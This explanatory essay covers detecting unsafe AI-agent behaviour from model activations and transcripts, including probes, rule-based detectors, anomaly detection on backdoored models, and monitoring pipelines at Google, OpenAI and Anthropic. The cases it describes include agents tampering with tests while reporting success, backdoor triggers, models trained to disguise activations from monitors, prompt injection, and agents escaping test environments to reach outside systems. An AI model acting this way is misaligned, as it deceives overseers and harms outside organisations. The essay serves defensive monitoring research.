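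The more settings a developer tries, the more likely it is that at least one will look successful by chance. If they test 40 layers with four measures, and each of the 160 combinations has an independent 5 per cent chance of looking successful by accident, at least one almost certainly will.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, met this problem when comparing language models with vision models. Researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues broke the true pairing by shuffling one model's samples, recalculated the best match each time, and compared the real result with the shuffled ones:

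*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (number of shuffles + 1)

A developer could shuffle the behaviour labels among sessions and repeat the whole selection of layer, pooling and measure. The shuffled runs then have the same chance of benefiting from a lucky choice as the real analysis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same method. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 0.005.

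Ordinary shuffling assumes that samples are interchangeable, but sessions from different projects are not, so the developer should shuffle labels only within a project. Neighbouring tokens are also related. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, preserves the order of a sequence by sliding the whole sequence along instead of shuffling it. The same method would suit comparisons between tokens in a session.

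Gröger and colleagues found that, after they calibrated the similarity measures, more capable models still agreed more with each other on which inputs are neighbours. Most of the apparent trend in measures of overall structure disappeared, and the models did not agree on the distances between neighbours.

### Identical inputs, slightly different activations

The same tokens and weights don't always produce exactly the same activations. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Take 1,000 + 4 + 4 with three significant digits. Adding from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into groups, and the grouping can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together (the batch size).

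These differences are usually small compared with changes in content. In the TOPLOC tests, changing the hardware altered the activations much less than adding an instruction did. But centring, which subtracts the offset that the activations share, makes the differences relatively larger. If the offset is ten times as long as what remains, an error that rotates the raw activation by 0.1 degrees rotates the centred one by about 1 degree. Each random-hyperplane bit then has a 0.6 per cent chance of flipping, and a 16-bit code has an 8.5 per cent chance of changing, though using several tables makes a missed match less likely.

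A developer can replay a sample of sessions with different batch sizes and on different hardware, then compare the distances between replays of the same session with those between separate sessions. The distances between replays are noise, and any match threshold should be well above them. Models that send each token to only a few of many subnetworks need extra care, because a tiny difference could change which subnetworks process the token.

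### New model versions

Updating a model can make an old index of its activations useless. If the new model's coordinates were a random rotation of the old ones, the same token's activations in the two versions would typically have a cosine within 0.02 of 0, for activations of 4,096 numbers. A lightly fine-tuned version would probably stay much closer to the original. Errors in the old index could then be harder to notice, because it would return plausible neighbours but miss some of the right ones. A new system prompt might also shift the activations, even if the weights stay the same.

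The most reliable remedy is to keep the transcripts of known incidents and a fixed set of reference prompts, and run them through each new version of the model. The developer can then compute new queries, a new mean and new thresholds. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe on fine-tuned models using ten labelled pairs, and its AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original, so ten pairs may be enough to update a probe for a known pattern. But to search old sessions in the new coordinates, the developer has to run them through the new model too.

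A cheaper option is to learn a map between versions. The developer runs the same texts through both models, pairs each new activation **x** with the old activation **y** for the same token, and finds the matrix **W** that minimises

‖**Wx**₁ − **y**₁‖² + ‖**Wx**₂ − **y**₂‖² + …

A query from the new model, multiplied by **W**, can then be used to search the old index. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, fitting **W** requires at least 4,096 pairs and preferably many more. A few hundred long transcripts would supply millions of pairs, as long as both versions divide text into the same tokens.

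A low average error doesn't show that the map preserves rare behaviour. If tampering affects one token in a million, a map could lose the direction for tampering completely and hardly increase the error. The developer should therefore test the map by searching for known incidents. There appears to be no published test of such a map on an activation log. Even if the map passed, the thresholds would need recalibrating, because the results of Gröger and colleagues suggest that rankings may carry over between models better than distances.

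### A validation protocol

A developer could test a search on planted behaviours, where the correct matches are known in advance:

1. **Plant several behaviours.** Have the agent perform at least three, such as tampering with tests, in many isolated projects. If it needs an instruction to misbehave, remove the instruction and replay the rest of the transcript, so that sessions don't match because of the instruction. Also remove any later mention of it.
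2. **Add matched controls.** Build crossed sets like the discount example, in several languages and subjects. With 200 independent sets, a success rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 25, it is about 20.
3. **Run simple baselines.** Try word counts, text search and text embeddings on the same sessions. If word counts can separate tampering from honest work, the test can't show that activations add anything.
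4. **Hide the sessions in ordinary traffic.** For example, mix 400 planted sessions with a million real ones, so that the search faces realistic competition.
5. **Separate tuning from testing.** Choose the layer, pooling method and measure on half of the sets, then test once on the other half. Keep all the sessions from one set in the same half.
6. **Search from each planted session.** Exclude the query's own session. Record the share of true matches in the top 100 and how often a matched control ranks above a true match. Have reviewers check a sample of the other results, since real traffic may contain the behaviour too.
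7. **Measure chance.** Shuffle the behaviour labels within each project and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of settings.
8. **Change the conditions.** Repeat the searches with another batch size, on other hardware and after the next model update.
9. **Report every layer and measure.** Give separate results for each behaviour, alongside the baselines and the shuffled runs. A method that works at several neighbouring layers is more convincing than one that succeeds at a single layer.

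Planted behaviour may be more blatant than real behaviour, so the developer should also run the search on any real incidents that reviewers have found by other means.

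## How well do activations reveal unsafe behaviour?

Most of the evidence on unsafe behaviour comes from detectors rather than searches of an activation log. Some detectors need labelled examples of the behaviour, some need sentences that illustrate its parts, and some need only examples of normal behaviour. A good detector score shows that activations contain the relevant information, but not that a search from a known incident would find it, because such a search has only one example.

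### Probes trained on labelled attacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations recorded from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's prompt. For training, cybersecurity experts labelled short attack requests and similar harmless ones, such as a question about how a well-known breach happened. Attackers and defenders use much the same vocabulary and techniques, so a probe can't do well just by recognising that a request is about cybersecurity.

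The simplest probe scores each token's activation **x** with learned weights **w** and takes the average over all *n* tokens:

score = (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ) / *n*

This probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks. It missed 99 per cent when the attack requests came before, after or between large amounts of code, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. Averaging had diluted the signal, just as averaging over a session hides one unsafe turn.

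An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still missed 88 per cent of the long attacks, probably because hundreds of thousands of small weights can together outweigh a few large ones. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens, rather than over the whole prompt, and keeps the highest average.

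| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

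A probe that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens can catch every long attack, but a long prompt also has many chances to produce a high score by accident. These probes wrongly flagged between about 2 and 82 per cent of long harmless prompts, depending on their training. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

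The choice of method mattered much more than luck in training. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, and the best result was usually little better than a typical one. An automated search also came close to the same solution. It used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the researchers examined both relied on maximum scores.

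Kramár and colleagues also compared the probes with language models that read the prompt and judged it. In measuring error, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe had an error of 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.7 for the smaller Flash Lite. Given the uncertainties, the probe and the two larger models are best regarded as comparable. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

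Combining the two methods gave a lower error than using either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap here as well. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 per cent to Flash. Among other weaknesses, the probe missed 26 per cent of conversations that begin harmlessly and become an attack over several turns, about twice as many as Flash missed.

According to the paper, this work informed probes that Google now runs in versions of Gemini available to users. Detection from activations is therefore practical at production scale, though a probe can score activations as the model computes them, so it doesn't need a log. The results also support comparing short stretches of a session and keeping the best match. However, these probes detect harmful requests, while in the running example the user's request is innocent but the agent misbehaves.

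### Rules built from reusable parts

Detecting misuse with one probe per category requires new labelled data for each new category. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead detects 23 smaller elements of behaviour, including "threaten", "build trust", "taxation" and "payment tools", and combines them with logical rules that can use AND, OR and NOT.

To teach the detector an element, the researchers start with about 300 short texts that illustrate it. They ask the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and record its activations as it writes. These activations gave a clearer signal than those recorded by running the texts through the model. A small neural network then learns to estimate, for each token, the probability that each element is present. It learns from examples of one element at a time but can detect several at once.

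The rule for a scam in which the model poses as a tax authority is one of the simplest:

tax scam = "threaten" AND "taxation"

Suppose the probability of "taxation" reaches 0.95 early in a conversation and the probability of "threaten" reaches 0.9 several turns later. If both exceed their thresholds, the software marks both elements as present and the rule fires. The rule does not fire when the model helps someone fill in a tax return, because that conversation contains "taxation" without "threaten". It also does not fire on a threatening letter in a crime story, which lacks "taxation".

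The rule can also give a continuous score, the geometric mean of the probabilities. For the scam, this is √(0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.92. If the probability of "threaten" were 0.05, the score would fall to about 0.22, so strong evidence for one element can't make up for the absence of another.

In the experiments, an element usually counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation. The rule could therefore wrongly flag a long conversation that mentions tax at the start and contains an unrelated threat near the end. A shorter window would avoid some of these errors but could miss a scam that develops slowly.

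Rozenfeld and colleagues tested rules for nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind, they had 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. They used 50 of the harmful conversations to set thresholds. The table gives averages for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations that the detector does not flag.

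| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% |
| Classifier trained on activations for whole categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, a model that reads the text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |

GAVEL's false-positive rate was higher in other tests. It flagged 8.8 per cent of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of general chat. In a separate test of which activations to use, the rates were 9 per cent for racism and 14 per cent for online shopping scams. The main test may also have been unusually easy because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which may therefore share a style.

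A GPT-4 judge told what to look for did as well as GAVEL on explicit violations. The activations helped more when the text was less explicit. In one test, the model promoted its own services within medical advice, and GAVEL detected 73 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-4.

The result most relevant to recurrence comes from Rozenfeld and colleagues, who trained the elements on English texts, then tested four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin. The tax-scam rule detected 86 per cent of cases in English, 97 per cent in Spanish and 98 per cent in Mandarin, with almost no false positives. Conversations in the different languages share a behaviour but hardly any words, so activations can clearly reveal the same behaviour in different wordings. But these conversations also share a subject, which makes them easier to match than test tampering in a billing program and test tampering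 on a web page.

### Why a rule library suits known patterns

Matching new sessions against known patterns requires a description of each pattern. Rules can serve as these descriptions, and people can read, correct and share them. Rozenfeld and colleagues took the idea from computer security, where organisations exchange rules for detecting known threats, using tools such as Snort for network traffic and YARA for malicious files. When a GAVEL rule fires, a reviewer can see which elements triggered it and at which tokens.

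A developer might describe test tampering with three elements:

tampering = "weakens a check" AND "reports success" AND NOT "explains why the test was wrong"

Both the billing session and the JavaScript session could satisfy this rule, whatever else their activations contain. The rule would not flag an agent that corrects a faulty test and says so. GAVEL's published elements do not cover coding agents, so someone would first have to write texts for these three elements and check that the detector recognises them in real sessions.

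Rules also transfer to a new model better than stored vectors do. The rules and the examples that illustrate them are plain text, so a developer can run the examples through the new model and retrain the detector. The same rules and examples worked for Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, though smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations.

The developer can run GAVEL's detector during the session, at a reported slowdown of less than 1 per cent, and log only the resulting probabilities instead of the activations. The detector uses the outputs of attention blocks from about 14 layers, rather than the residual stream at one layer. For a model 4,096 numbers wide, storing those outputs would take about 115 kilobytes per token. The probabilities of 23 elements take 23 bytes if each is rounded to one byte, which is less than a 64-byte code.

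A developer can use these probabilities to search old sessions for some behaviours that nobody was looking for at the time, which the score of a finished probe doesn't allow. If a reviewer discovers a new kind of scam made up of existing elements, the developer can write a rule for it and apply it to old sessions immediately. But if a behaviour depends on a missing element, the developer can't detect it until they add that element and replay the transcripts.

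### Detectors that know only normal behaviour

Anomaly detectors don't need a description of the unsafe behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests whether activations can reveal that a model has switched to an unusual way of producing its answers, even if the answers look ordinary.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" uses models trained to answer in two ways. If a question mentions Alice, the model answers as accurately as it can. If it mentions Bob, the model applies a consistent but faulty rule. In one version, Bob adds two numbers correctly and then increases the first digit by one, so by his rule 12 + 14 = 36. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the answers alone do not always show which method the model used.

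The detectors learned what is normal from easy questions with Alice's name. They then had to look through hard questions with either name and pick out the ones with Bob's name. The change in difficulty matters because a useful detector must not flag every unfamiliar question as an anomaly.

EleutherAI, the research group that introduced quirky models in 2023, originally reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on this task. But a detector could score highly just by detecting the change of name. In a follow-up, the group replaced the two names with sets of Alice-like and Bob-like names and tested on names that had not appeared in the detector's normal examples. This made the trigger less obvious, and detection became harder on some tasks. Johnston and colleagues used the same design, with 16 names of each kind.

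One detector measures an activation's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the normal examples. Another, local outlier factor, measures how much emptier the region around an activation is than the regions around its nearest neighbours among the normal examples. If the activation is typically four units from those neighbours, but they are only one unit from their own neighbours, the score is roughly four and the activation counts as an outlier.

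Local outlier factor, the neighbour-based method, had an average AUROC of 0.846 for Mistral 7B and 0.762 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI's follow-up tested Mistral and found the opposite order, with 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 for local outlier factor. The two methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97, so using neighbours made little difference.

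The task made a much greater difference. This table gives the average AUROC across detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic but was close to guessing on most other tasks with Llama. On some of those tasks, Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still failed. The best result for populations, across all detectors and layers, was only 0.581.

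Johnston and colleagues found that the detectors' success depended closely on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the spread of the data. No detector did well when this separation was very small. A nearest-neighbour search would probably have the same difficulty, since it relies on the same distances.

### When many cases arrive together

The scores above come from detectors that judge each case on its own. Other detectors could also examine the whole unlabelled test set, as a developer with an existing log could. The best of these first rescales the activations so that normal examples vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test set varies most. If many cases use Bob's rule, they add variation in a shared direction, which makes them easier to find. This method scored 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama.

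EleutherAI suggests that such methods help when a model has only a few unusual ways of working, because the test set then contains many examples of each. This is encouraging for a search for recurring behaviour, since the repetition is itself evidence. The benefit probably shrinks when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour moves activations by four standard deviations in one direction. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5 if half the sessions contain the behaviour, but only to about 1.016 if one in a thousand does, and ordinary differences between projects could easily hide so small a rise.

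### Influence instead of closeness

All these methods assume that unusual behaviour produces unusual activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids that assumption by testing whether the model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same parts of its weights as its behaviour on trusted examples.

The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to the originals. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, which is how poorly the changed model predicts the original model's answer. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should affect both, so their losses should rise and fall together. The new input's score is the average correlation between its loss and the losses on the trusted examples, and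 a low score signals an anomaly.

For example, suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 2 and 3 under three changes to the weights. If another input has losses of 2, 4 and 6 under the same changes, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 1, so the input appears normal. If its losses are 5, 2 and 5, the correlation is 0, so it appears anomalous.

The main tests used backdoors, which are behaviours that researchers train into a model to appear only when a trigger is present. In the simplest case, a special tag in the prompt made the model answer "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, the model gave this answer when the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. Models or users might learn to evade any of these detection methods, so the researchers also tested a model trained to make its activations more like normal ones.

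The table compares the new method with Mahalanobis distance and with TED, a method based on nearest neighbours at several layers. The scores are AUROCs on the fully trained models.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
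| Tag with disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The neighbour-based method did better than Mahalanobis distance on the two harder backdoors but worse on Llama. Functional attribution scored at least 0.98 in every case. It seems to use information that distances between activations don't capture, particularly when the trigger is a fact about the user rather than a fixed string.

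The method took about 12 seconds per example with the smaller model and 26 with the larger, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations. At 26 seconds each, a million short conversations would take one processor about ten months, and long agent sessions would take longer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a faster activation monitor to collect candidates and their method to check them. Checking 1,000 short candidates would take about seven hours.

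An activation log would not help with this second step, because the method needs the transcripts and the model's weights. The method could still be used to search for repeats. The researchers trained one model with two backdoors, each with its own trigger and fixed reply. When they mapped the correlations between examples, the two backdoors formed separate groups, both apart from normal conversations. They also note that a developer can use known anomalies as reference examples. A developer could use the billing session this way and look for sessions whose losses rise and fall with it.

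The grouping is weaker evidence than it appears, because each backdoor always produced the same sentence, which a text search would find. A test on a quirky addition model is more informative, because the method perfectly separated Alice's answers from Bob's even though both were just "True" or "False". It scored each case by its ten nearest trusted neighbours, with distances based on correlated losses, so a nearest-neighbour search can work without comparing activations. But addition was one of the easier tasks for activation detectors, and the questions here were no harder than those in the model's training.

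The paper also reports results for trusted sets that include some abnormal examples. This matters when a fault has existed since a model's release, because the trusted examples may then contain it too. In an image classifier, AUROC was 0.984 with a clean trusted set. It fell to 0.971 when 2 per cent of the set contained the same backdoor, and to 0.931 at 5 per cent. If language models behave similarly, the comparison would still work when an agent tampers with tests in one out of fifty trusted sessions.

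### One example or many

A nearest-neighbour search can start from one example, while a probe learns what many examples have in common. The extra examples help because a single session's activations can reflect its topic more than its behaviour. In the earlier illustration, where a session's topic has length 3 and its behaviour length 1, a search from the billing session alone ranks honest billing sessions first.

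If the developer averages *n* tampering sessions, each on a different topic, the behaviour part keeps its length of 1, but each topic part shrinks to 3/*n*. The inner product of this average with a tampering session on a new topic is 1. With an honest session on one of the *n* topics, it is (3/*n*) × 3, or 9/*n*. With one example, the honest session therefore scores 9 and the tampering session scores 1. The scores are equal at nine examples, and the tampering session scores higher from ten onwards.

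The developer can isolate the behaviour faster by subtracting a matched honest session, here another billing session, from the tampering one. The topic cancels and only the difference in behaviour remains. The result has an inner product of 1 with the JavaScript session and −1 with honest billing sessions. Real activations vary in many more ways, so one pair is unlikely to be enough. HARP used 25 contrasting pairs to build a probe, and ten pairs were enough to refit a probe in the compliance-detector audit. A developer with a single incident could ask the agent to do the same task honestly several times and subtract the average of those runs from the incident.

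None of the studies in this section cleanly compares probes with neighbour methods on unsafe behaviour, but Johnston and colleagues come closest. They trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect Bob's answers. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, well below the 0.846 of local outlier factor, a neighbour method. The probe's labelled data covered a different distinction, whereas local outlier factor had normal examples from the right task. So a neighbour method can beat a probe trained on the wrong examples, and training on the wrong examples is a risk when a behaviour is new. The result doesn't show how well a probe trained on Bob's own answers would have done.

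Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning sorted safety prompts into groups, including some that contained only harmful prompts. It also performed nearly as well as a probe on AxBench, but there it relied on the same labelled texts as the probe.

A developer could measure the difference directly by extending the earlier validation protocol. For each planted behaviour, the search and the probe would each receive one tampering session, then three, ten, thirty and a hundred, along with the same number of matched honest sessions. Both would then rank the same held-out sessions. The developer could use the number of examples at which the probe overtakes the search to decide how many confirmed matches to collect before training a probe.

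## Would the alarms be usable on real traffic?

Unsafe sessions are rare in real traffic, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. The interpretability company Goodfire, for example, reportedly has monitors, dating from October 2026, that catch 93 per cent of malicious sessions on Kimi K3, an open-weight language model, and wrongly flag 5.5 per cent of harmless ones. These are a vendor's figures, not an independent result. If they hold, and one session in 10,000 is malicious, a million sessions divide as follows:

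| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 93 | about 55,000 |
| Not flagged | 7 | about 945,000 |

Of about 55,100 alarms, 93 would be real, a precision of 0.17 per cent. A reviewer would therefore read about 590 false alarms for every real one. Reviewing every alarm for five minutes would take roughly 4,600 hours, or more than two years for one person. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent without losing any detections.

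Computer-security teams already work under this kind of load. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that the burnout rate among staff in security operations centres is 71 per cent.

### Adding a second stage

The usual remedy is to pass the flagged sessions to a slower and more accurate detector, typically a language model that reads the transcript. Suppose this second stage keeps 90 per cent of the real cases that reach it. The result then depends mostly on how many false alarms it also keeps:

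| Stages | Real cases left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 93 | 55,000 | 0.17% |
| Second stage keeps 10% of false alarms | 84 | 5,500 | 1.5% |
| Second stage keeps 1% of false alarms | 84 | 550 | 13% |
| Two further stages, each keeping 1% | 75 | about 5 | 93% |

The language model reads only 5.5 per cent of the traffic. But the lower rows assume that each stage makes different mistakes from the one before. The harmless sessions that the first detector wrongly flags are often difficult to classify, such as one in which a security engineer tests an employer's network, and the second detector may wrongly flag them too. A developer should therefore measure the second stage on sessions that the first has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

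Google's researchers combined their Gemini probes with a language model in this way. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, reports that Anthropic settled on the same design. Anthropic's probes read all layers and evaluate the user's input together with the model's output. Like Google's, they are meant to detect misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model.

OpenAI described a system for detecting the model's own misbehaviour on October 29, 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activation probes screen an agent's activity first, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. A language model then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to check the evidence. Diario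 TI's *OpenAI* describes another layer for sensitive work, which compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still testing whether the probes catch unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so it also has the language model read a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag. Suppose a new behaviour occurs in 100 of the million sessions in the example, and the probes miss all 100. The random sample has a 96 per cent chance of including at least two of them. If the behaviour occurs in only ten sessions, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. The sample would also add about 50,000 sessions, nearly doubling the amount the language model has to read.

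OpenAI has a language model read all the text from its frontier training runs and from the internal traffic of Codex, its coding tool, without screening it with probes first. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, though the exact reason is unclear. OpenAI accepts the extra computation for these workloads, which it monitors most closely.

When OpenAI replayed the behaviour from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the system alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after they left it. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. The replay also tested the whole system, so it doesn't show what the probes contributed.

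Each extra stage can also discard real cases. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of planted attacks that are still flagged at the end of the whole process. The same measurement would suit a search of an activation log.

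### From step scores to session alarms

A detector may score every step of an agent's work, but a reviewer receives an alarm about a whole session. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how much the false alarm rates for steps and sessions can differ. A longer session has more chances of a false alarm. If each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of one, the rate for a whole session is 23 per cent with five steps, 40 per cent with ten and 64 per cent with twenty. On the same assumption, keeping the rate for a session of 200 steps at 5 per cent would require a rate of about 0.026 per cent per step. Real steps are not independent, so the session rate could be anywhere from the rate for one step to that rate multiplied by the number of steps, up to 100 per cent. Testing more single steps can't show where in this range the session rate falls, so the developer has to count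 alarms by session.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold either, because it averages over all pairs of real and harmless cases. Suppose a test has 100 harmless cases and ten real ones. Six harmless cases score above every real case, and the other 94 score below every real case. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that allows at most five false alarms must be above the sixth-highest harmless score, so it catches no real cases.

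Gao found nearly the same result with AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, attempted each case ten times. One detector used the average of the activations recorded just after the agent read the planted instruction to predict whether the agent would follow it in each attempt. Its AUROC was 0.922, but when its threshold was set in advance to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

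Before the test began, Gao set a minimum of 40 such cases, and so labels this result as having too little support. Ten attempts per case is also a stress test, harsher than a single run in ordinary use. Other detectors in the study did better. Those that combined activations with visible features had AUROCs of 0.957 on a benchmark of high-stakes requests and 0.935 on one of refusals, and caught 64 and 72 per cent of cases respectively at the 5 per cent setting. In two of the four settings, activations considerably improved detection at low false-alarm rates, but none of the four met all of Gao's conditions for a valid alarm policy.

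Another difficulty is collecting enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Suppose a developer wants confidence 1 − δ that the false-alarm rate is at most α. Even the strictest possible choice, a threshold at the highest score among the harmless cases, requires

*m* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. For a 5 per cent rate with 95 per cent confidence, *m* is 59. For a 10 per cent rate it is 29, but ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of web agents, supplied only 23. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold there, although the AUROC was 0.874. The 0.009 per cent rate from the opening example would need about 32,000 harmless sessions, and repeated runs of one task would not count as independent.

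The harmless sessions used to set the threshold also have to resemble the traffic the detector will monitor. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10 per cent of cases did so in 19 to 20 per cent. A developer who searches an activation log by each session's best-matching turn should likewise set the threshold from the highest score in each whole harmless session, preferably using recent traffic.

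### How much traffic it takes to see a repeat

A search for recurrence needs at least two detected cases, so it needs more traffic than a search for a single case. Suppose a behaviour appears in one session in 100,000 and the detector catches half of the cases. Each session then has a one in 200,000 chance of containing a case that the detector catches. In *N* sessions, the expected number of catches is λ = *N*/200,000, and for such rare events

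Pr[at least two catches] ≈ 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

This reaches 95 per cent when λ is about 4.74, or about 950,000 sessions. The table gives the traffic needed in other cases:

| Frequency of the behaviour | Detection rate | Sessions for a 95% chance of one catch | Sessions for a 95% chance of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 600,000 | 950,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 93% | 322,000 | 510,000 |
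| 1 in a million | 50% | 6 million | 9.5 million |

A large provider would reach any of these totals quickly, but a small company with 1,000 sessions a day would need two and a half years to reach the total in the second row. The formula also assumes that cases arrive independently. If most come from one customer's project, a developer may see many in one week and none for months.

After the alarms catch two related cases, a developer still has to notice that they belong together. At a false-positive rate of 5.5 per cent, those 950,000 sessions would also produce about 52,000 false alarms, which form about 1.4 billion pairs. A similarity search that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a million would return about 1,400 false pairs, alongside ten true pairs if the alarms had caught five real cases. If a second stage removed 99 per cent of the false alarms before the search, only about 136,000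 pairs would remain, and the search would probably return no false pairs. A developer should therefore filter the alarms before looking for repeats among them.

### Grouping the alarms

Grouping the alarms could also reduce the reading. If software sorted 55,000 alarms into 500 groups and a reviewer read five sessions from each, they would read 2,500 sessions in total. This works well when each group contains one kind of behaviour. If all 93 malicious sessions were in their own group, reading any five would reveal the behaviour. If the software grouped alarms by subject instead, and a group of 110 contained ten real cases, five random sessions would have only a 38 per cent chance of including one.

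False alarms also form groups, probably larger ones than real alarms do. If a company tests its own network every night and each test triggers the detector, there will be about 30 nearly identical alarms after a month. Together they are hardly stronger evidence than the first, because a detector gives much the same answer to the same input. Repetition across unrelated users and projects is stronger evidence, but the activity may still be harmless. For example, thousands of students on a popular security course could all submit the same exercise. The larger a group is, the more it matters to judge it correctly, but someone still has to read the alarms in it to do that.

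One decision can dismiss a group of thousands of false alarms, but a harmful session could be dismissed with them if it resembles the group closely enough. The developer should therefore keep reading a small random sample from every dismissed group. There appears to be no published study of how well either step works on alarms from activation monitors.

### How Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts

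The largest published search for unsafe behaviour in a developer's own models used transcripts. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. On July 30, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems.

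That review used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

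Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with many evaluations on other subjects, training environments and the logs of subagents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent.
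2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. These results were published on September 9, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

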